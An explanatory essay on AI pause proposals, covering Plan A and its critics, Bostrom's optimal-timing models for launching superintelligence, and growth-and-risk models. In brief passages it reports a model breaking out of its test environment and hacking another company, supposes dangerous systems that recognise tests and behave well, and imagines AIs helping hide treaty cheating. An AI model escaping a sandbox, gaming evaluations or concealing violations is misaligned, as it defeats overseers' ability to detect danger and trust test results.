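The most direct benefit would be more time for alignment research. Kokotajlo expects that developers will need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, study what they have built, and sometimes start again with a different design. Those stops could easily add up to more than a few months. He doubts that even ten years would be enough for human researchers alone, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking at a hundred times human speed, could solve the problem in a few years. In Plan A, people therefore need the extra years mainly to make those AI researchers trustworthy. Whether extra time would improve safety that much is an empirical question, which a later section discusses.

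An agreement could also reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. Kokotajlo compares safety measures to seat belts and airbags, which make a car more expensive. An aligned system may likewise take more money, computing power or time to build than an unaligned one, and a company in a close race may be unwilling to spend the extra. For example, developers can monitor a system more easily if it reasons in readable English. If another form of reasoning worked better, a company in a race would be tempted to switch to it, but it would have less reason to switch under Plan A.

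Slower change would give institutions time to adapt. Governments would have to find new ways to support people who lost their jobs to AI. Kokotajlo worries that governments would care less about citizens whose work they no longer needed. AI advisers might help people decide faster, but people would still think at their usual speed. If AI systems went from ordinary to superhuman in a year, voters and legislatures would hardly have time to respond.

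Delay might also spread power more widely. In an intelligence explosion, a company a few months ahead could become far more powerful than everyone else. Plan A holds the leaders back and makes companies publish their research so that other companies and countries can catch up. Scher and colleagues expect that if a company built an aligned superintelligence under present conditions, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Their treaty would give governments time to set up better arrangements before anyone builds one.

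Publishing research would also help outsiders find mistakes. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes preparing a report on the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems. METR had to ask narrow questions and wait for official answers, which the companies could redact. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door. With full access, outside scientists could look for problems they had not thought to ask about. The researcher admits this is a lot to ask, because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead.

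Delay alone provides only one of these benefits, extra research time, and only if people use it for safety work. Companies that paused for six months and then resumed the same race would have as much reason to cut corners as before. The case for slowing down therefore largely supports an agreement that changes how companies and governments behave.

### The answer to Bostrom

Bostrom argued in 2003 that people should build superintelligence early because it could protect them from other dangers. Scher and colleagues reply that those dangers are much smaller than the danger from superintelligence itself. They expect AI to make wars, engineered diseases and tyranny more likely even before superintelligence exists. But they think humanity could probably survive these, whereas it could not recover from a hostile superintelligence.

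The result of the two-technology calculation depends heavily on these estimates. Suppose superintelligence has a 90% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and all the other dangers during the delay together have a 10% chance. Waiting is then safer if it lowers the superintelligence risk even slightly, to below about 89%.

At a 10% superintelligence risk, which Scher and colleagues also consider enough for a halt, the result depends much more on the other dangers. If those add up to 1% during the delay, the superintelligence risk has to fall to about 9.1% to keep the total risk at 10%. If they add up to 10%, no amount of safety work can make waiting safer. Even if a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable, on Bostrom's argument that alone does not justify a halt, because waiting may be just as dangerous.

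Kokotajlo's figures strongly support delay. He thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the race continues. Suppose that means a 50% chance of catastrophe, and that Plan A would reduce it to 15%. Going ahead immediately would then be safer only if the chance of some other catastrophe during the delay exceeded about 41%. But this assumes that governments adopt the plan and keep to it. A slowdown that collapsed halfway could be worse than none.

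Alexander comes closest to the reasoning of Bostrom, who in 2014 also weighed the risk from AI against the risks AI could reduce. Alexander lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics and failing politics among the things AI could save us from, but says they worry him much less than dangerous AI arriving within five years. As alignment work makes AI safer and the other dangers grow, he thinks further delay will eventually do more harm than good. He expects that to happen after decades, not centuries.

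Neither version requires people to give up superintelligence permanently. Malo Bourgon of MIRI said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would be great to build one some day if people could steer it properly. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Under Plan A, people would get some of the protection Bostrom hoped for without waiting for superintelligence, because expert-level AI could cure diseases and help build defences against new ones. The same AI could help someone make a biological weapon, so the scenario confines the riskiest industries to zones that all the governments involved can monitor.

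### Objections to Plan A

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects a wide range of objections to the plan. Mowshowitz doesn't endorse the plan but thinks it deserves serious work. He considers the strongest objection to be that superintelligence is not coming soon. He thinks this is wrong, but agrees that anyone who believes it should oppose the plan, since it would then achieve very little for the sacrifices it requires. The programmer Vitalik Buterin, who is unsure how fast AI will advance, suggests that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have ignored many supposed red lines before.

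Maxwell Tabarrok asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Anthropic's much later Mythos model safe. In his view, alignment has improved along with capability and will keep improving because customers want it. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, replied that under the plan, developers would advance quickly to expert-level AI and pause only then, when they would have much more relevant systems to study. His reply addresses the point about 2023, but not the claim that the market will produce enough safety without a pause.

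#### The danger of a breakdown

Tom Davidson makes the most detailed criticism in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. Under the plan, governments hold back dangerous software methods from about 2030, but computing power still grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion could take less than a day.

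A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* thinks these speeds are too high. Some research involves waiting for the result of one step before starting the next, and more chips don't shorten the wait. Even an explosion lasting a few months would be dangerous, though.

The AI Futures Project knew of the problem, and Davidson had raised it when he commented on a draft. It proposes that each country be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal. The new American data centres would be in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. Chips would also stop working without regular permission from the rival country. If the deal failed, both sides would return to roughly the computing power they had before it.

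Davidson doubts that governments would go through with this. They would have to detect cheating almost at once, because even a few days' delay could be fatal. Millions of expert-level AIs might be helping to hide the cheating. Governments would then have to destroy their rival's data centres, knowing that the rival would destroy theirs. To stop the rival from rebuilding, they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy.

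Davidson therefore leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments stop building up computing power and let software improve slowly. This would leave less computing power available for an intelligence explosion. Governments could also add chips later if software proved too dangerous, whereas getting rid of chips is much harder once people depend on them. However, large models that reason in readable language are probably easier to align than small, efficient ones that don't. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer and remains sympathetic to the plan overall.

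How much his criticism matters depends on how dangerous the present course is. If an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, making it faster changes little. But if the risk is 10% because limited computing power would prevent an explosion, the plan could create a new danger.

#### Would governments agree, and could people trust them?

The blogger 1a3orn (2026), in *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan gives each country the power to cripple the other's economy but no procedure for settling disputes, so governments would have to bargain with and threaten each other over every questionable training method. 1a3orn adds that experts might disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had begun, whereas a missile launch is easy to recognise. Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal,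 but that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present one.

1a3orn also doubts that China would see a need for a deal. The American lead in AI was about eight months and might shrink, and China was ahead in many other industries, including batteries and robots. Kokotajlo conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but the United States would then have more reason to. That makes a deal more likely only if both countries would accept some division of power. Mowshowitz suspects there may be no such division if China insists on equality from the start.

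Other critics fear the governments themselves, because inspectors who can see what AI chips are doing could also read people's conversations with AI. The plan allows some services to keep no record of these conversations, but 1a3orn pointed out that the computing power limit for services that guarantee privacy is about a millionth of the limit for those that don't. Kokotajlo answered that the plan would still work with much more private use, and without its ban on releasing the weights of advanced models. He also argued that surveillance would be worse if a few companies or one government controlled the best AI.

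Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, calls Plan A central planning and prefers ordinary trial and error. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replies that the plan creates no world regulator and gives people ten more years for trial and error. It also says that the American government can already inspect data centres and take control of AI companies, so making research public would spread that power. That is a fair point about research, but making research public does not guarantee that governments would respect users' privacy.

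#### The objection that it is still too fast

Soares calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen but doubts that it would work as written. He expects that people and AIs working together on alignment would settle on wrong answers, and that people would continue when they should stop. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence alarming enough to persuade leaders to switch to a full shutdown. One of the plan's authors conceded to the AI Futures Project's readers that it may be very difficult to make AIs wise enough to take over the hardest decisions, and that the team should have thought about this more carefully.

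Another reader objected to publishing AI research because if someone discovered a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware and published it, controls on large data centres would no longer help. The reader wanted to restrict communication between researchers, which goes further than the draft treaty's ban on dangerous research. Kokotajlo replied in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to them if there was enough political support. He added that a full shutdown "might even be better than Plan A".

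## The case for reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly

Like the AI Futures Project, Bostrom would save the pause for a late stage, when developers have advanced systems to study. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he favours moving quickly to that stage and then pausing, usually for months or a few years rather than a decade. His main reason is that people keep dying during any delay.

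Bostrom compares the timing of superintelligence to the timing of heart surgery. The best date for the operation depends on the danger of waiting, the chance of a better surgeon, how much the patient cares about distant years, how much better they would feel afterwards and how willing they are to gamble. He gives each of these a number and calculates when to launch superintelligence.

Bostrom counts only people who are alive today and leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He also says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. When readers on LessWrong objected to the focus on existing people, he replied that he would not argue that this stance is correct, only that it may be one component of a more plausible view. Other critics, including Haggstrom in *Full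 speed ahead!*, object that Bostrom's paper ignores whether people would consent to the gamble.

### Launching now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom estimates that people have 40 years left to live without it, based on a worldwide life expectancy at birth of about 73 and a median age of a little over 30. He assumes that medicine developed with superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which corresponds to another 1,400 years of life on average.

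Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years is more than 40 years, so *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as it is now, the limit would rise to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

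Bostrom warned that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model, because the model only compares averages. At that risk, people would have a 97% chance of dying immediately, and the average comes from the 3% chance of living for many centuries. Few people would take that gamble, and some of the later models account for their reluctance.

The 97% is also a limit on the chance that everyone dies, not on the chance of misalignment. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so on these assumptions the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher.

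### How long to wait for a safer launch

People can also wait for the launch to become safer. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Waiting one year lowers it to 45%, which raises a person's chance of surviving the launch by five percentage points. The person has a 2.5% chance of dying of something else during that year, but they had only a 50% chance of surviving the launch anyway, so this risk reduces their overall chance of survival by about 1.25 points, and they should wait. Once the probability of catastrophe has fallen to 10%, another year of waiting adds one point and subtracts about 2.25, so they should launch.

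Bostrom finds the date at which the gain and the cost are equal. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly hazard of death before the launch, which is 1/40, and *m*<sub>1</sub> the hazard after a successful one, which is 1/1,400. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the catastrophe probability today and *r* the rate of safety progress, expressed as a continuous rate. If the catastrophe probability falls by 10% a year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Someone who waits *t* years can then expect to live for

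E(*t*) = (1 − e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>

more years. The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. The total is highest when the wait is

*t*<sup>∗</sup> = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)].

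If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately.

If safety work cuts the probability of catastrophe by 10% a year, the best wait is about 9.4 years when that probability starts at 50%, and about eight months when it starts at 20%. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the probability has fallen to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*), or about 19%. One reader of the LessWrong version of Bostrom's paper worried that people who recalculated every year would keep getting the same answer and never launch. That would happen if safety work stalled while the risk was still high, but the remaining wait gets shorter as long as the probability keeps falling towards 19%.

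The table gives the best waits for several rates of progress.

| Yearly safety progress | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
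| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who programmed the model found the misprint.)

Very slow and very fast progress in safety research both favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, people die during the wait and the risk barely falls. If it is very fast, people should insist on a much lower risk, but they reach it so quickly that the wait is still short. The longest waits come at rates in between. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait peaks at about 9.6 years, when progress is about 7.5% a year.

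The risk people take by launching early therefore differs greatly between the top and bottom rows. It is 1% with 90% progress, but with 1% progress they accept a risk of up to 69% because they have no good way to reduce it within their lifetimes.

### What impatience, a better life and caution change

In the basic model, a year of life in the distant future counts as much as one now. Many people care less about distant years, so Bostrom adds a discount rate, usually 3% a year. At that rate, a year of life a decade from now counts for about a quarter less than one now.

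Discounting future years makes a long life after the launch much less valuable. At a 3% discount rate, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 years of life today, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the life people already expect, instead of 35 times as much. If the only options were launching now or never, the highest tolerable risk would fall from 97% to 44%.

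Discounting makes less difference when people can wait and safety improves quickly. With 10% safety progress and a 50% risk, it increases the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. But with 1% progress and an 80% risk, it increases the best wait from 14 years to 76. Very few people alive today would live to see that launch, so for today's population a 76-year wait is hardly different from never launching.

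Bostrom then supposes that life after a successful launch is better as well as longer. This favours an earlier launch, since waiting means more years of the worse life. With an initial risk of 50%, the optimal wait falls to 6.7 years if life after launch is twice as good, and to 4.1 years if it is ten times as good. Even if it were infinitely good, people would still wait about 3.6 years for the risk to fall to 34%, because a better life also means a greater loss if the launch fails.

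Better life after the launch can also reverse the effect of discounting. If life is equally good before and after, impatient people prefer to launch later, because they care less about the centuries they might gain. But if life after the launch is twice as good, they want the improvement soon, so raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

The last of these refinements is risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom therefore assumes that extra years become less valuable as a life gets longer. If *x* is the discounted, quality-adjusted length of a life, its value is proportional to *x*<sup>1−γ</sup>, and a higher γ means more caution. He uses γ = 0.26, from research in health economics.

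| Model (each row adds to the one above) | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Risk aversion, γ = 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

All the waits in the table assume 10% yearly progress. Even in the last row, people launch with a risk of 18–21%, roughly a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

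A γ of 0.26 represents fairly mild risk aversion. Someone with that value would refuse to flip the coin for twice their remaining life but would accept it for anything over about 2.6 times as much. Refusing even ten times as much would require a γ of about 0.7. With that value in the same model, the waits for starting risks of 20% and 50% are about 5 and 11 years. Bostrom is right that more caution does not rule out an eventual launch, but for people who think the risk is 20%, it lengthens the wait from about one year to five.

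### Why the pause should come late

In the models so far, developers can launch at any time and safety improves at a steady rate. Neither assumption is realistic, so Bostrom separately models phase 1, the wait before AGI is ready to deploy, and phase 2, any pause after that.

In phase 2, researchers can test the real system under controlled conditions instead of relying on weaker ones. They can also increase its capabilities gradually and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall", a burst of rapid progress. The burst would not last, because researchers would solve the easiest problems first. He therefore splits phase 2 into four stages.

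The table shows one of his eight scenarios, in which AGI is five years away and launching it today would carry a 50% risk.

| Stage | Length | Yearly safety progress | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: before AGI | 5 years | 5% | 38.7% |
| Phase 2a: first study of the real system | 0.3 years | 70% | 27.0% |
| Phase 2b: further rapid progress | 1 year | 25% | 20.2% |
| Phase 2c: back to the earlier pace | 5 years | 5% | 15.6% |
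| Phase 2d: slow, fundamental research | no limit | 2% | keeps falling slowly |

In the first 1.3 years after AGI, the risk falls by almost half. Researchers working at the phase 1 rate would need more than 12 years to achieve the same reduction. This is why a late pause is much more valuable in the model than an early one of the same length.

The best pause depends on the starting risk and on how long safety researchers have already worked when AGI arrives. In these scenarios, safety improves by 5% a year in phases 1 and 2c.

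| Years until AGI | Pause if today's risk is 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | none | 3.6 months | 11 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The values 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in the table because each marks the end of a stage, when progress slows. It is often best to wait until the end of a productive stage and then launch. Bostrom chose the stage lengths as illustrations, so the table is not evidence that a real pause should last 1.3 years. It does show that a short pause is best if safety progress is rapid at first and then slows sharply.

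#### Hurrying through phase 1

Bostrom also considers a version of his model in which people can shorten phase 1, the time before AGI. If AGI is ten years away and today's risk is 50%, the best choice in the model is to reach it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Nobody could do that, and he thinks the date of AGI may be hard to change much, since it depends largely on technical difficulty and competitive investment. But the result explains why he favours speed before the pause.

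Launching AGI 1.3 years from now, after a brief pause, carries a 26% risk of extinction. Launching it in 11.3 years, after ten years of ordinary safety work and the same pause, lowers that risk to 16%, but about a quarter of the people alive today would die before then. Including those deaths, a person now alive has about a 72% chance of surviving an early launch and a 64% chance of surviving a late one. The early launch is therefore better for existing people on average, although it makes extinction considerably more likely.

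Under the model, people should hurry less when the starting risk is higher. If AGI is five years away and today's risk is 80%, they should not speed up at all and should pause for 2.2 years once they reach it.

Bostrom sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", like a ship that crosses open water quickly but has to slow down near the dock. He is more tentative about slowing down than the slogan implies. He wants developers to be prepared to do it, depending on what they learn when they get there.

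#### If the danger begins before the launch

In Bostrom's models, AI cannot cause a catastrophe until someone launches it, so developers can study AGI for a year without any risk from the system itself. This is a strong assumption, because the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked another company had not yet been deployed.

The economist Gan (2026) drops this assumption in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The danger builds up throughout, both from using capable models and from training stronger ones.

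Gan studies a policy that puts the pause first. A company starts by using all its computing power for safety research, then develops more capable models along the path it would otherwise have followed. Its computing power has grown in the meantime, so it needs a smaller share for development and can use the rest for safety. In Gan's example, the policy reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% while delaying development by no more than a year. The example relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not on measurements, and nobody knows how productive safety research is.

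Gan accepts that safety research may be more productive later, as Bostrom assumes, but later research cannot protect anyone from a catastrophe that has already happened. The best time to pause may therefore be before the most dangerous systems exist, even if Bostrom is right about the windfall. Gan's pause would still come much later than one that began today, because it would start once AI can do its own software engineering.

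### If death rates change

Waiting is harmful in these models because 2.5% of people die each year, so Bostrom considers what would happen if that rate changed around the time AGI became possible.

Bostrom thinks a sudden change in the death rate would more likely be a rise than a fall. Systems slightly weaker than AGI could help people make biological weapons, build swarms of armed drones or start a major war. Medical benefits would take longer, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Higher death rates favour shorter pauses. In the scenario with AGI five years away and an 80% risk today, doubling the death rate shortens the best pause from 2.2 years to 1.3.

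A treatment for ageing would have the opposite effect. If the yearly death rate fell from 2.5% to one in 1,400 as soon as AGI existed, the best pause in the same scenario would be 7.4 years for people with a discount rate of 3% and 22 years for people with a rate of 1.5%. At 3%, discounting is a stronger reason not to wait than the 2.5% death rate was, so removing most of the deaths makes less difference.

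Even before the treatment arrived, people could plan to launch AGI in 50 years if they became confident that the treatment would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years. Bostrom estimates that their risk of dying in those 50 years would be about the same as their current risk over less than ten years.

One reader of the LessWrong version objected that Bostrom calculates the effect of such a breakthrough without estimating how likely it is. This is a serious gap, because people who expect medicine to defeat ageing within a few decades have much less reason to gamble on superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, as would progress in cryonics, the preservation of people after death in the hope of reviving them. But he noted that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

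### Letting tests decide the date

In the last model, unlike the earlier ones, people don't know how dangerous the system is. When AGI becomes available, its probability of causing a catastrophe could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and Bostrom treats all seven values as equally likely. Developers can learn more about the risk by testing the system.

Developers run a test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another 20%. A system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 10% of the time, and one with an 80% chance fails 80% of the time. If developers think these two levels are equally likely, a pass raises the chance that the system is the safer kind from 50% to 82%. But if the possible risks are 10% and 20%, a pass raises that chance only to 53%. Developers can therefore use the tests to identify a very dangerous system, but not to establish that a fairly safe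 one is safe enough.

Bostrom calculates whether launching or waiting is better for each date and each set of beliefs that developers could hold by then. The resulting policy makes the launch date depend on the evidence, so developers launch early if the system keeps passing tests and wait if it keeps failing them.

If AGI were available today and later safety progress were 5% a year, the best fixed pause without tests would be 3.9 years. With tests, developers would wait an average of 1.4 years for a system with a starting risk of 1%, 4.9 years for one at 50% and 8.9 years for one at 99%. Averaged across all seven starting risk levels, testing would lengthen the wait to about five years and lower the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%.

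Tests can also shorten the average wait before launch. If later safety progress is 10% a year, they cut it from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the average risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. People accept the slightly higher risk because they no longer waste years waiting to launch systems that were safe from the start.

The benefit is small in both cases, about 3–4% on Bostrom's measure of how well things turn out. One reason is that developers in the model run very few tests. In the 5% scenario, the first four tests come after about 2 months, 7 months, 20 months and 6 years. Real developers would test far more often and could use the results to guide their research.

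The model is also too optimistic in assuming that dangerous systems fail tests more often. If these systems recognised the tests and behaved well, developers would become more confident in them. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to delay a launch when the results are bad.

### Who gains from an early launch

The figure of 40 remaining years is an average, and the best date varies widely between people. With 10% yearly progress and a 50% risk, the basic formula gives a wait of 9.4 years for the average person, about four months for someone with ten years left, and almost 13 years for someone with 60 years left. People whose lives are poor or painful also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

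Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off, as many theories of justice recommend, favours an earlier launch date. Old and sick people are worse off because they have little time left, and they cannot wait for a safer launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, so poverty does not reverse the argument.

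Who gets priority depends on what makes someone worse off. If people who have already lived a long time count as fortunate, the young get priority, and they have more time to wait. Bostrom rejects this idea with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim. He prefers to compare the total length of people's lives. In rich countries that tends to favour the old, since younger people can expect to live longer thanks to more decades of medical progress.

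Another view is that about 70 years make a full life and that further years add little. This would justify a considerably later launch, because the old would lose little by waiting, the young could lose years that everyone agrees are valuable if the launch went badly, and the centuries after a successful launch would count for much less. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

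Because people also care about each other, grandparents might accept a later date for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. Bostrom expects these preferences to roughly cancel out.

### The assumptions that matter most

The most important assumption is that only existing people count. Under it, an ordinary death matters as much as a death from extinction, and ordinary deaths are far more common. Suppose people cared only about existential catastrophes, and the hazard from causes other than AI was 0.1% a year. With safety progress of 10% a year, they would launch when the risk from AI had fallen to about 1%. Starting from 50%, that would take about 38 years instead of 9.4.

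Even a small concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. A reader of the LessWrong version of Bostrom's paper recalculated the basic model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly safety progress, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. The chance of extinction at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%, and people would still expect to live for about 1,000 more years, instead of 1,120.

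The result also depends on how much longer people live after a successful launch. Several readers called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. In the basic model, even if people lived forever, the wait with a starting risk of 50% would fall only from 9.4 years to 9.1. But if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, that wait would rise to about 19 years, and the wait with a starting risk of 20% would rise from eight months to almost 11 years. One reader also feared that the new treatments would reach only the rich, in which case everyone else would share the risk of the launch without living longer.

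The rate of safety progress is just as important, and nobody knows what it is. In the models, with a 50% risk, people should launch immediately if progress is 1% a year but wait more than nine years if it is 10%. The models also treat time as the only drawback of waiting, and death as the worst outcome of a launch. They leave out the ways a pause could backfire, which Bostrom lists separately, and fates worse than death, such as permanent enslavement.

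Finally, the advice to hurry depends on whether developers can pause once they reach AGI. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, but he estimates present leads at a few months, less than the 1.3 years his models often recommend. In the earlier scenario, with AGI ten years away and a 50% risk today, hurrying without a pause would be worse even for people alive today, whom it is supposed to help. If developers reached AGI immediately but competition forced them to launch without a pause, existing people would have a 50% chance of surviving. If developers took the full ten years and then launched without a pause, safety work would have reduced the risk to 30%, and people alive today would have about a 55% chance, even after allowing for those who died in the meantime.

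## The case for faster progress and for protective technology first

Bostrom wants to reach AGI quickly because people die while they wait for it. Some economists defend faster technological progress by arguing that it is the way out of a dangerous period. Their argument would apply even to someone who cared only about humanity's long-term survival. Other writers care less about the overall pace and want protective technologies to arrive before the dangers they address.

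### Growth as a way out of a dangerous period

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled an economy that produces consumption goods and safety goods. Consumption raises the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe, for example through dangerous biotechnology, and safety goods such as laboratory protection lower it. Under moderate assumptions, the risk rises at first, then falls as people become rich enough to spend heavily on safety. In a revised version (2020), Aschenbrenner concluded that faster growth during this "time of perils" initially increases the risk but improves humanity's chance of surviving in the long run.

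Together with the economist Philip Trammell, he later put the argument in a simpler form. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin by supposing that the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. The world passes through each level once, and the risk it runs there depends on how long it stays. If δ(*A*) is the hazard rate at technology level *A*, and *s*(*A*) is the speed at which technology advances there, the cumulative hazard is

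*X* = ∫ δ(*A*)/*s*(*A*) d*A*,

and the chance of survival is e<sup>−*X*</sup>. Doubling the speed at every level halves *X*.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.2% a year during a dangerous period and negligible afterwards. The total risk is 18.1% if the period lasts 100 years and 9.5% if people get through it in 50.

If progress stopped partway through the period, the risk would keep accumulating and reach 86.5% after a thousand years. Stagnation is therefore safe only if existing technology is harmless. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might then be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again. If such disasters recurred often enough, one of the replays would presumably end in catastrophe.

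On this reasoning, faster progress can be safer even if the next technologies are more dangerous than present ones. People would have to face those dangers anyway, and they would reach the safer levels of technology beyond them sooner. The argument depends on such levels existing. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain in the end, and a temporary burst of progress would not change that.

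### Why richer people might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the risk to fall as people get richer, because an extra dollar of consumption then matters less to them and staying alive matters more. People therefore become willing to give up more consumption for safety, even if they care little about the distant future.

How quickly this happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists also call this rate γ, but Bostrom's γ applied to length of life. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, and if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that humanity can survive in the long run only if γ is above 1, because otherwise people never spend enough on safety to bring the risk down fast enough.

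In their main example, γ is 1.5, the economy grows by 2% a year, and the present risk is 0.1% a year. The risk rises for about 25 more years and then falls, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

This is a small gain for such a large leap. If the leap also raised the risk of launching superintelligence from 10% to 11%, the two effects would cancel out. Slowing down would do similarly little harm, since halting all technological progress for ten years would reduce the chance of survival by about 0.65 percentage points.

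The result also depends on two conditions that may not hold for AI. One is that all technologies speed up together. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, so speeding up other technology can reduce the chance of survival to zero. Advocates of slowing AI fear that alignment research could fall behind in the same way.

The other condition is that governments respond sensibly to risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of faster progress, and they cite work by Shulman and Thornley, who consider present policy far from optimal. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2019 draft, pointed out that countries, however rich, may build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals.

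The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the original model for a different reason. According to *Summary*, a forum post about his work, he thought the most worrying risks probably come from new technology rather than consumption, so consuming less would not necessarily reduce them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this problem because it makes risk depend directly on technology. But it still assumes that people can buy enough safety by giving up consumption, which is doubtful for AI if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, however much they spend.

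### When the advance itself is dangerous

The dangers discussed so far are all state risks. Developing a technology can also carry step risk, as with a risky laboratory experiment or the first launch of a superintelligence, and the speed of development affects step risk differently.

If the dangerous period in the earlier example also includes one experiment with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 26.3% over 100 years and 18.6% over 50. The faster path is still safer, but only because it reduces the risk that accumulates over time. If hurrying raised the experiment's risk to about 19%, that advantage would disappear.

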